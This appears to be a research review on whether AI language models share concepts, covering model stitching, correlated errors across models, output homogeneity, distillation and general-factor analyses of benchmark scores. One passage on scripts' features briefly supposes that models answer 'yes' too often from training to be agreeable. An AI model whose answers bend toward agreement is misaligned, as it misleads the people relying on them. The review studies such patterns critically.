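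They hoped to use the space to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Positions in the space distinguished arithmetic from factual questions 98% of the time, but this did not help, because Qwen or SmolLM2 did best on all four types of task. A question's position predicted whether Pythia would answer correctly only because it reflected the type of question. Pythia had failed every arithmetic question and answered most factual ones correctly. Among factual questions alone, position did not clearly predict whether Pythia would be right.

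The lack of benefit from choosing between models is weak evidence about shared concepts, because choosing helps only if the models have different strengths. OLMo's results are more informative because they show that a model can organise texts much as other models do without using that organisation to answer questions. Its final layer matched the other models' well, yet it answered none of the questions correctly and gave much the same unrelated reply to every question.

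### Joining the layers of two networks

Model stitching tests more directly whether one network can use another's representations. It joins one network's early layers to another's late layers through a connecting layer. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* defines the stitching penalty as the error of the combined network minus the error of the network that supplied the late layers.

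For image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points. It was at most 5 points between networks trained with and without labels, although CKA for such pairs varied from 0.35 to 0.9. The two measures can disagree because CKA counts every direction in which the points vary, while the connecting layer can discard directions that the late layers do not use. When Bansal and colleagues used early layers with random weights as a control, the penalty was high. They took the low penalties between trained networks as evidence that good networks learn similar representations.

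Later results made this interpretation doubtful. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports that stitching worked unexpectedly well even between layers at very different depths. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) deliberately joined networks that had learned about different things. In the table, the "early part" supplies the representations, and the scores are for connections just before the last layer.

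| Early part | Late part | Accuracy when joined | Late network's accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that sorts plain colour patches | Network that reads grey digits | 100% | 99% |
| Network that sorts ten classes of photographs | Network that recognises ten birds by song | 88% | 78% |
| Random vectors in clusters, with no network | Network that sorts photographs | 100% | 76% |

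The colour patches contained no digits, so the first network could not have passed on any information about digits. Smith and colleagues propose that the connections worked because the representations formed well-separated clusters. If ten cluster centres are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any ten places, so it can send red to the place for "3" and green to the place for "7" even if the colours and digits are unrelated. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues added more noise to the random clusters so that they overlapped.

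These tests used new pictures but no new classes. A connecting layer that had learned where to map nine colours would have no basis for mapping a tenth. The criticism applies much less to the text translators, which had to map thousands of different unseen passages. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, a similarity score related to CKA. Similar representations can therefore guarantee a good stitch, but Smith and colleagues' examples show that dissimilar representations can also be stitched well.

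One remedy, proposed in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), is to train the connecting layer to reproduce the second network's own activations instead of the correct labels. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that this was not enough. At deep layers, a network that recognised objects normally still appeared compatible with one that had learned to rely on a coloured pixel added to each picture to indicate its class.

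Athanasiadis and colleagues' test starts with random noise and adjusts it until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents a real picture. If that network relies on the pixel, the artificial picture only has to contain the right pixel, so it may not look like a cat. They then train the connecting layer on these artificial pictures, using the second network's responses to them as the targets. If the second network responds to different features, these targets are misleading and the joined network does badly on real pictures. In this test, agreement between the two networks fell to chance, while networks that differed only in their starting weights remained much more compatible. They have tested this only on image classifiers.

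### Stitching language models

Language models are harder to join just by relabelling clusters, because they must distinguish tens of thousands of possible next tokens in a space with at most a few thousand dimensions. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined smaller and larger models from the same family. They trained the connecting layer to reproduce activations rather than to predict text.

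On the usual measure of error in predicting text, the small version of GPT-2 scored 3.07 and the medium version 2.77. Combining the small model's early layers with the medium model's late layers gave an error of 3.08, so the medium model's late layers could use the small model's representations about as well as the small model's own late layers could. The result was worse for Google's Gemma 2 models. The two-billion-parameter version had an error of 2.52 and the nine-billion-parameter version 2.36, but combining the smaller model's early layers with the larger model's late layers gave an error of 3.28.

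The same maps can also translate individual directions between models. After translation, probes trained on a small Pythia model worked nearly as well on a larger one as probes trained on the larger model itself. Chen and colleagues also translated steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. These were intended to make a Gemma model reply in a language other than English. For some languages, the translated vector worked about as well as the model's own, but for others it had almost no effect.

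When a direction translated from one model to another changes the reply in the same way, the later layers of both models must use it similarly. Retrieval tests cannot show this. But the choice of language is a simple property, and the result does not show that two models would combine concepts in the same way when solving a problem.

It also does not show what caused the similarity, because the models in each family had learned from the same data. Jha and colleagues used embedding models with different training datasets, but such datasets can contain many of the same web pages. To separate the effects of shared text and shared tasks, researchers could train models on collections with no documents in common, vary the tasks, and measure how well translation works in each case.

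## Similar answers and shared errors

Translation and stitching require access to a model's internal vectors. The developers of many leading models keep these private, so outsiders can compare those models only by their answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adds that answers are easier to interpret than internal vectors. It also cites an argument by Geirhos and colleagues that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes.

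Similar answers don't prove that models share concepts. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have very different representations even when their output probabilities are nearly equal. Two models can also make the same mistake for different reasons. If asked for the capital of Australia, one model might answer "Sydney" because its training text contained that claim, and another because it picks a country's best-known city when it lacks better information.

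Shared errors are better evidence of shared concepts than shared correct answers are. Any good model tends to reach the correct answer, whatever its method. Two models with 90% accuracy will both be right on about 81% of questions even if their successes are unrelated. But most questions have several wrong answers, so if two models keep choosing the same one, their errors must have a common cause.

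### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
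| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models chose wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both answer a question wrongly, they choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Sharing a developer adds only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds about five points, less than sharing a developer or a base architecture does.

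Some pairs of models are probably not independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Random choice is also a low baseline, because test writers try to make wrong options tempting. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and one attracts 70% of all mistakes while the others attract 15% each. When two models both err, independently of each other, they will choose the same wrong option 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of the time, not far below the 60% on HELM. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by estimating how tempting each option is from the errors of all the other models. But the correction also removes the effect of any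 misconception common to all models, which is what is of interest here. A better baseline would be how often two people who are both wrong choose the same option.

Goel and colleagues developed a measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities that models assign to the options. The observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over questions. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If they give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and every question has m options, it is

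expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1).

The score is then (observed − expected)/(1 − expected), which is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for perfect agreement. For example, if both models give the correct answer an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a score of 0.25.

They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The score rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and this trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. The score was only slightly higher for harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

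Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the errors that better models share. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of questions and every model gives the true answer to them. These questions would make up 7.5% of the apparent errors for a model that scores 60%, but 30% for a model that scores 90%. Better models would seem to share a larger proportion of their errors because they make fewer real ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives an example from a test of hard science questions, where the key lists option B but all four models tested chose D.

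The multiple-choice format can also create patterns in models' errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) changed the order of the answer options for 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors followed the options' letters rather than their content, and this pattern depended on a single small model.

Forecasting avoids both problems, since events settle the answers and there are no options to choose from. However, the error correlations reported in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) are no evidence that the models share anything. The paper found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. If half the events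 happen, two forecasters who give unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.25 will have errors that correlate at 0.80.

### Questions with no correct answer

Models also tend to give similar answers when many different answers would be acceptable. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses per request from each. When they asked 25 of the models for a metaphor about time, most responses were variations on "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of phone cases.

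Jiang and colleagues measured how similar the responses were in meaning by computing the cosine similarity between their vectors from an OpenAI embedding model. The average for two different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. Randomly paired responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they note that this comparison only gives a sense of the scale. Any two descriptions of a phone case will be more alike than a description of a phone case and a poem.

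*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) compared answers from 23 open-weight models with people's answers to the same 390 requests in 13 languages. Each request had about three human answers. The average similarity was 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in 12 of the 13 languages.

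The exception was Basque, in which people's answers were more alike than the models'. Of the 13 languages, Basque has the least online text, measured by Wikipedia articles, and it is among the three that the models translate into worst. One possible reason is that the models had less Basque text in common to learn from. Another is that the smallest models often wrote incoherent Basque, and incoherent texts do not resemble each other. Davey and colleagues found that a model's answers vary less from one attempt to the next in languages it translates into well, even after they excluded cases where models often replied in the wrong language. That result compares answers from the same model, so it does not explain the similarity between models.

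Length may also make the models' answers more similar, since they were about four times as long as people's and two long answers have more room to cover the same points. Davey and colleagues ruled out length as an explanation for repetition within a model, but did not test whether it explains similarity between models. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco avoided the problem in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) by asking for numbers, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should reasonably give before entering a flat. On 25 such questions, the answers of 26 models varied less than those of 500 people. About half of the people judged what was reasonable, and the other half judged what was ideal.

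The embedding model may exaggerate the similarity. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how similar pairs of responses were in meaning. Embedding similarity correlated with the ratings at 0.42, while a method that matched the responses sentence by sentence reached 0.61. The researchers also compared 18 models and found that different models tend to say similar things in different words. The average distance between embeddings was 0.10 for two responses from the same model, 0.18 for responses from different models and 0.90 for random pairs. On a measure of overlapping phrases, the distances were 0.84, 0.94 and 0.99 in the same order, so different models' wording overlapped little more than that of random pairs.

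Qiu and colleagues also compared models released from 2024 to 2026. Each new generation repeated itself more, but models did not generally become more like one another. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and increased on 14 of them. Many of these measures concern form, such as the use of lists and headings, and overall meaning did become more similar, so the results do not contradict the finding that more accurate models share more errors.

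Tieman and Markou tested whether models that give similar open-ended answers also make the same errors. They compared 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended requests by meaning and by how much smaller the responses became when a program compressed them together. The compression measure detects shared patterns in the text, and they adjusted it for length and character frequency. Pairs of models with fewer shared patterns chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, although the average correlation was only −0.22. Once the researchers took these patterns into account, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors, so models whose answers have similar meanings do not necessarily share misconceptions.

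### Agreement on a falsehood

Models could give similar answers because they describe the same world, learned from the same web text, or received similar training from developers after pretraining, or because some learned from the outputs of others. Describing the same world is often enough to explain why models agree on correct answers, but it cannot by itself explain why they agree on false ones. For that, they must also have similar gaps or errors in their data, or fill gaps in the same way.

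In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked four models from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3) ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether the script runs from right to left and whether people use it for religion. Fukui checked the answers against a database he or she had built. The models answered between 74.5% and 81.5% of the questions correctly, and all four were wrong on 172 questions.

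If the models' errors were independent, one would expect only about five such questions. But some questions are harder than others, which makes shared failures more common whatever the cause. And because there are only two possible answers, models that are all wrong must give the same answer. The direction of the errors is more informative. In 137 of the 172 cases, the models answered that a script had a feature that it lacks according to the database.

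Seventy-five of these were about religion. Fukui suggests that web text contains a lot about the sacred uses of scripts such as Hebrew and Ge'ez and little about the everyday uses of less familiar ones. The models would then have learned to associate non-Western scripts in general with religion. If so, they agree because they share a piece of conceptual structure that reflects how people have written about scripts rather than how scripts are used.

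But the database may be wrong about some of these cases. Fukui acknowledges that experts could reasonably disagree about which scripts count as religious. A script used mainly for government may also have recorded prayers, which would make "yes" a fair answer. Without the question about religion, 97 unanimous errors remain. In 62 of them, the models credit a script with a feature that it lacks according to the database. Some of these are doubtful too. The models answered that the Egyptian hieratic and demotic scripts run from right to left. This counts as an error in the database, but it matches standard descriptions.

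The models also differed in which scripts they got right. Their accuracy across the 300 scripts correlated at only 0.37 to 0.58, whereas their tendency to say "yes" or "no" too often on each of the ten questions correlated at 0.86 to 0.98. This pattern fits Fukui's explanation, since models that lack facts about a script may rely on the same general associations. It also fits a general habit of answering "yes", which could come from training models to be agreeable. Asking the questions in reverse, for example whether a script is purely secular, would help distinguish the two explanations. A general habit would lead models to answer "yes" to both versions, while an association with religion would lead them to answer "no" to the reversed one.

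Fukui's study makes shared web text a plausible explanation for these errors. But Fukui did not examine the models' training data, so the study does not rule out similar later training or copying between models.

### Web text, later training and copied answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) provides independent evidence that models pick up errors from text. It notes that large training datasets contain many factual errors, which models can reproduce after pretraining, and that later training reduces some common misconceptions. Later training can therefore remove shared errors as well as add them.

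In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and later training on metaphors. They began each prompt to three base models with "Sure! Happy to help" so that the models would continue in the style of an assistant. The table gives each model's most common image and the percentage of its 100 metaphors that used it.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
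|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

The models had the same favourite for doubt and for language, and related favourites for hope. None had gone through instruction tuning, so this kind of agreement does not require it. But recent pretraining data may include text written by chatbots, so the base models could still have learned some of these preferences from other models.

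Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama model on about a thousand examples. When they added one metaphor that used the model's favourite image for a topic, the model used that image much more often. When they added one comparing time to a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers. Their conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one is too strong, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor about time were enough to make the model use it.

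How much variety a model loses also depends on the training method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning for reasoning removed 45–80% of a base model's variety in meaning, depending on the task, while reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model preserved 71–105% of it. But less variety within each model does not necessarily make models more alike, since Llama could write only about rivers and OLMo only about thieves.

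Copying between models is harder to measure because companies rarely disclose it. In distillation, developers train one model on another's outputs, which can pass on the first model's mistakes as well as its skills. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate multilingual training material for smaller Qwen models.

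A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers in turn now build products on Chinese open models.

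Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, a common safeguard, so that distillation would not distort their results. But two developers may have trained on the same third model's answers, which weakens this safeguard. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and AI-written training text as possible causes of the similarity they found, but say the exact causes are unclear.

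### Experiments that could separate the causes

The obvious test is to train models on separate data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) calls complete independence unattainable for today's largest models, so researchers would have to use smaller ones. They would also have to control the claims in the documents, because two collections with no document in common can still contain the same myth.

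One way to do this is to invent a writing system and add descriptions of it to two otherwise separate collections of text. In the first, only priests would use the script, while in the second, merchants would use it for their accounts. If only the answers of the model trained on the first collection describe the script as purely religious, the error comes from the text. A third collection could describe the script without mentioning its use. If the model trained on that collection also describes the script as religious, it must be generalising from what it learned about other scripts.

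Researchers could then give some of these models the same instruction tuning and others different kinds, and count shared errors before and after. To measure the effect of distillation, they could train one copy of a model on another model's answers and a second copy on human answers to the same questions. If the first copy shares more errors with the other model than the second copy does, the difference is due to distillation.

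Researchers would have the weights of all these models, so they could also check whether pairs that share more errors have more similar representations. Existing evidence gives little reason to assume that they do, since Usama and Chang found that models' representations were more alike on problems that few of the models solved.

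## Whether success across tasks shows general concepts

The first of the three inferences is that success on broad tasks requires general concepts. AI models in 2026 clearly succeed at very hard tasks in many fields, but it is much less clear whether a model uses one set of general concepts for everything or thousands of separate abilities that together cover the tests.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes two similar possibilities that would produce much the same test scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own unrelated work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything.

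### One factor behind many scores

Psychologists have a similar problem with people. Those with better verbal skills also tend to have better memories and spatial skills, and scores on a wide range of mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables that could account for such correlations. With a single hidden variable g, it assumes that

score on test j = λⱼg + a part specific to test j.

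Scores and g both have a variance of 1, and the loading λⱼ measures how strongly test j depends on g. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between tests j and k is λⱼλₖ. Suppose vocabulary correlates with arithmetic at 0.72 and with puzzles at 0.63, and arithmetic correlates with puzzles at 0.56. The squared loading of vocabulary is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. The other two loadings are 0.8 and 0.7. The average of the three squared loadings is 0.65, so g accounts for 65% of the variance in scores. In real data from people, g usually accounts for 40–50%.

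Correlations in real data never fit one factor exactly. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than factors in random data of the same shape.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied these methods to 591 language models and 12 tests of knowledge, reading, maths and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

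The factor may be stronger than in people partly because of the tests. They were long, which reduces random error, and all in text, with none for spatial ability. The three knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they hardly counted as separate tests. Ilić and Gignac had planned to fit a model with four narrower abilities under the general one, but it gave impossible results. The 65.6% comes from a model they chose after exploring the same data. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning skill gained from training on similar material.

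*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten tests. Other researchers have found three factors. The *ADELE technical blog* links such disagreements partly to the choice of tests, which should cover nearly all the relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI models may need a different one.

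Even a perfect set of tests would not settle whether models use general concepts, because a general factor describes differences between models, not how any one of them works. Suppose all models had the same general concepts and differed only in how many facts they had memorised about each subject. There might then be no general factor, even though every model relied on general concepts. A general factor can also appear among models that do not rely on general concepts.

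### Size, date and training effort

Suppose that knowledge of chemistry and skill at programming depend on entirely separate parts of a model and separate training data. Developers with large budgets buy more of both kinds of data. If the budget contributes a variance of 3 to each score and everything else contributes a variance of 1, the two scores correlate at 3/4 = 0.75, and the general factor behind that correlation is the size of the budget. Among models with the same budget, the scores do not correlate.

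*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) borrows a distinction from psychology between "psychometric g", a statistical summary of correlations between test scores, and "psychological g", a single capacity that causes those correlations. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart in models by removing the effect of model size or release date and checking what remains.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, controlled for model size, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, controlled for release date because developers rarely publish the size of their leading models. Zhu used data from a public leaderboard in July 2026, covering 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 tests. Krakauer also removed the trend over time, using 19 models and five tests.

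| Study | Removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Effect of size | Average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Trend with release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Trend with release date | First factor's share of variance common to the tests | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The percentages are not comparable between studies, because Zhu counts only the variance that tests share. The size of Zhu's drop is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

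Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is "best explained as a proxy for model scale". In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. When Kearns included model size and allowed for floors and ceilings in the scores, the analysis found three factors instead, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But allowing for floors and ceilings without including size gave almost the same result, with 41%, 37% and 14%. So the factor seems to have split because Kearns allowed for floors and ceilings, not because the analysis included size.

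In all three studies, much of the agreement between tests remains after the correction, but this does not show that a common mechanism produces it, because size and date are imperfect measures of training effort. In the example with chemistry and programming, suppose release date accounts for half of the variance from budgets. Removing the effect of date then lowers the correlation only from 0.75 to 1.5/2.5 = 0.60, although the two skills still have nothing in common. The correction can also remove too much. If newer models score higher because developers have found better general methods, removing the effect of date also removes the effect of those methods.

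Both explanations also fit a pattern that Epoch AI reports. The median correlation between scores on two tests is 0.79 when the tests are in the same category and 0.68 when they are in different categories, so subject matter makes only a small difference. But Epoch AI notes that comparing models released years apart raises correlations, because such models differ on almost any task.

#### What one score leaves out

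If developers work on abilities separately, some models should be better at certain tasks than their overall scores suggest. The second-largest component of Epoch AI's scores may be an example. Models high on this component did well at multi-step tasks that involve using software, and worse at vision and advanced maths. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and this had not made its models exceptional at maths. However, the component was only borderline significant.

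Zhu tested whether such differences help predict scores. For each of four tests of professional or tool-using work, Zhu predicted the scores from the other eleven tests. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. So a single average accounts for most of what distinguishes these models. Three factors predicted slightly better than the average with linear methods, which were the most accurate, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

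Krakauer makes a bolder claim, that gains in one ability partly trade off against others. After removing the general component from scores on five tests, Krakauer found that the ten correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. But the arithmetic alone would produce this average. The five tests had nearly equal weights in the general component, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero. If the remainders vary by the same amount, their average correlation has to be about −1/4, whatever the models can do. The individual correlations may still be informative. For example, the remainders for competition maths and hard science questions correlated at +0.59.

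Krakauer also reports that the first component's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards. The 64% figure comes from only four models, too few to confirm a second factor.

Epoch AI suggests a better test: measure an unusual ability that no developer has trained for, and check whether scores still correlate with general capability. It is hard to know what is unusual for a model when its training data are secret.

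### Defining a concept and using it

Factor analysis reduces each test to a single score. A more direct approach is to check whether a model uses one concept correctly in different kinds of task. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, start by asking why exams work for people. An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but that is enough because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question reveals the mistake.

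They formally define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant text as a valid or invalid use of the concept. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone correctly but its interpretation differs from f* elsewhere. The name refers to the story that Grigory Potemkin put up fake villages to impress Catherine the Great. Exams designed for people are valid for models if models can misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do.

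Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, produce an example under set conditions, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly identified that its own words did not rhyme.

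The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then had to judge in a new conversation which it was. The incoherence score measures how often the model contradicted itself.

| Model | Failure in classifying | Failure in generating | Failure in editing | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
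| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification and incoherence scores so that guessing would score 1. The average classification score of 0.55 therefore means that models gave the wrong answer about 28% of the time, not 55%. That is a high error rate for a model that has just defined the concept, but it is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models had some grasp of the concepts.

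Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models have conflicting representations of the same idea. This conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 much better than the others. Gemini 2.0 rarely contradicted itself, yet it failed more often than Claude 3.5 in all three tasks. Models like this may consistently interpret an idea differently from the graders, which is closer to an ordinary misunderstanding.

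One objection is that defining a concept is too easy a test of understanding it. Few teachers would accept that a student understands the quadratic formula before seeing the student use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated stricter tests, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly. Passing these tests only modestly raised a model's chance of getting ten further questions all right. But that standard is demanding, since a model that is right 90% of the time would meet it only 35% of the time if its errors were independent.

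Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a method that needs no human graders. A model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, answered them, and then graded its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then rejected its own answer. To catch models that approve everything, the researchers also had them write slightly wrong answers and grade those. The average failure score was 0.62, which means about 31% of the grades were wrong. The researchers call this score a lower bound, because the method misses cases where a model makes a mistake and then grades it as correct. But a slip in a long calculation would also count as a failure, so the score may not be a lower bound on how often models misunderstand concepts.

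The largest gap is that the researchers did not test people on the tasks, although they give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make. Some of the tasks require more than understanding the concept. For example, a person can know what a Shakespearean sonnet is and still write one with faulty metre. The examples of psychological biases were posts from an online forum, and reasonable people might disagree about which bias a post shows.

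The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to models in late 2026. Whatever the current rates, a model could learn to reproduce the many definitions in its training text without learning to apply them, much as the network that predicted orbits did so accurately without following Newton's law. Success at one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that a model has a general concept, unless the model can also apply the concept in other kinds of task.

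### Broad categories and fine gradations

Another way to look for general concepts is to compare a model's categories with people's. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Du and colleagues asked AI models which of three objects was the odd one out, collecting 4.7 million judgements across 1,854 everyday objects. They then gave each object a position along 66 dimensions and adjusted the positions to predict the models' choices. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or a food, and the objects formed clusters similar to those in people's judgements.

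*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion. It compares models' vectors with classic psychological data on which items people put in a category and how typical they consider each item. For instance, most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The vectors formed clusters that broadly matched human categories but only weakly reflected differences in typicality.

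The paper explains the difference as a trade-off between compression and meaning. Someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near the playground may remember only a big scary dog near some children. The shorter version is easier to store and keeps what matters most, but loses the breed and colour. By the paper's measure, models compress their categories more efficiently than people do, while people keep distinctions that count as inefficient by that measure but may be useful in a new situation. The paper notes that its measures do not capture every aspect of human abstraction or reasoning.

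The two findings are compatible because odd-one-out judgements mostly test broad categories. Picking the hammer from a robin, a penguin and a hammer only requires knowing that the other two are animals. The choice between a robin, a sparrow and a penguin depends on differences among birds, but such cases are rare in a random sample. If 1,854 objects were divided evenly into 20 categories, only about one random triple in 400 would contain three objects from the same category. A model's choices could therefore match people's on most triples even if the model barely distinguishes typical birds from atypical ones.

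A model may also encode fine distinctions that do not affect the distances between its vectors. Xu and colleagues found that a language model could rank animals by size or danger much as people do. The weak match on typicality may therefore mean that such distinctions have less effect on the overall arrangement of a model's vectors, not that the model lacks them.

People are not perfectly consistent either. They often disagree about which item is the odd one out, and they can fail to apply a concept they can define. Someone who can explain the sunk cost fallacy may still sit through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* makes a related point that exams do not always reflect students' true abilities. People have general concepts despite being inconsistent, so occasional inconsistency does not rule out such concepts in a model.

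A system can have general intelligence without using human concepts. Kearns argues that people and language models are different cognitive systems, so theories of human ability cannot simply be applied to models. People also group things differently for different purposes. A botanist groups tomatoes with berries and a cook groups them with vegetables, and both groupings apply to tomatoes neither has seen before. Similarly, a model may have a general concept of a bird even if it does not treat robins as especially typical birds.

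This reply does not apply to the failures that Mancoridis and colleagues found with haikus and rhyme schemes, because those concepts have fixed rules, which the models had stated correctly. A stronger test would use invented concepts, so that no model could have memorised their definitions. Researchers could explain each concept once to models and to people, then compare how well both groups recognise, produce and correct new examples.
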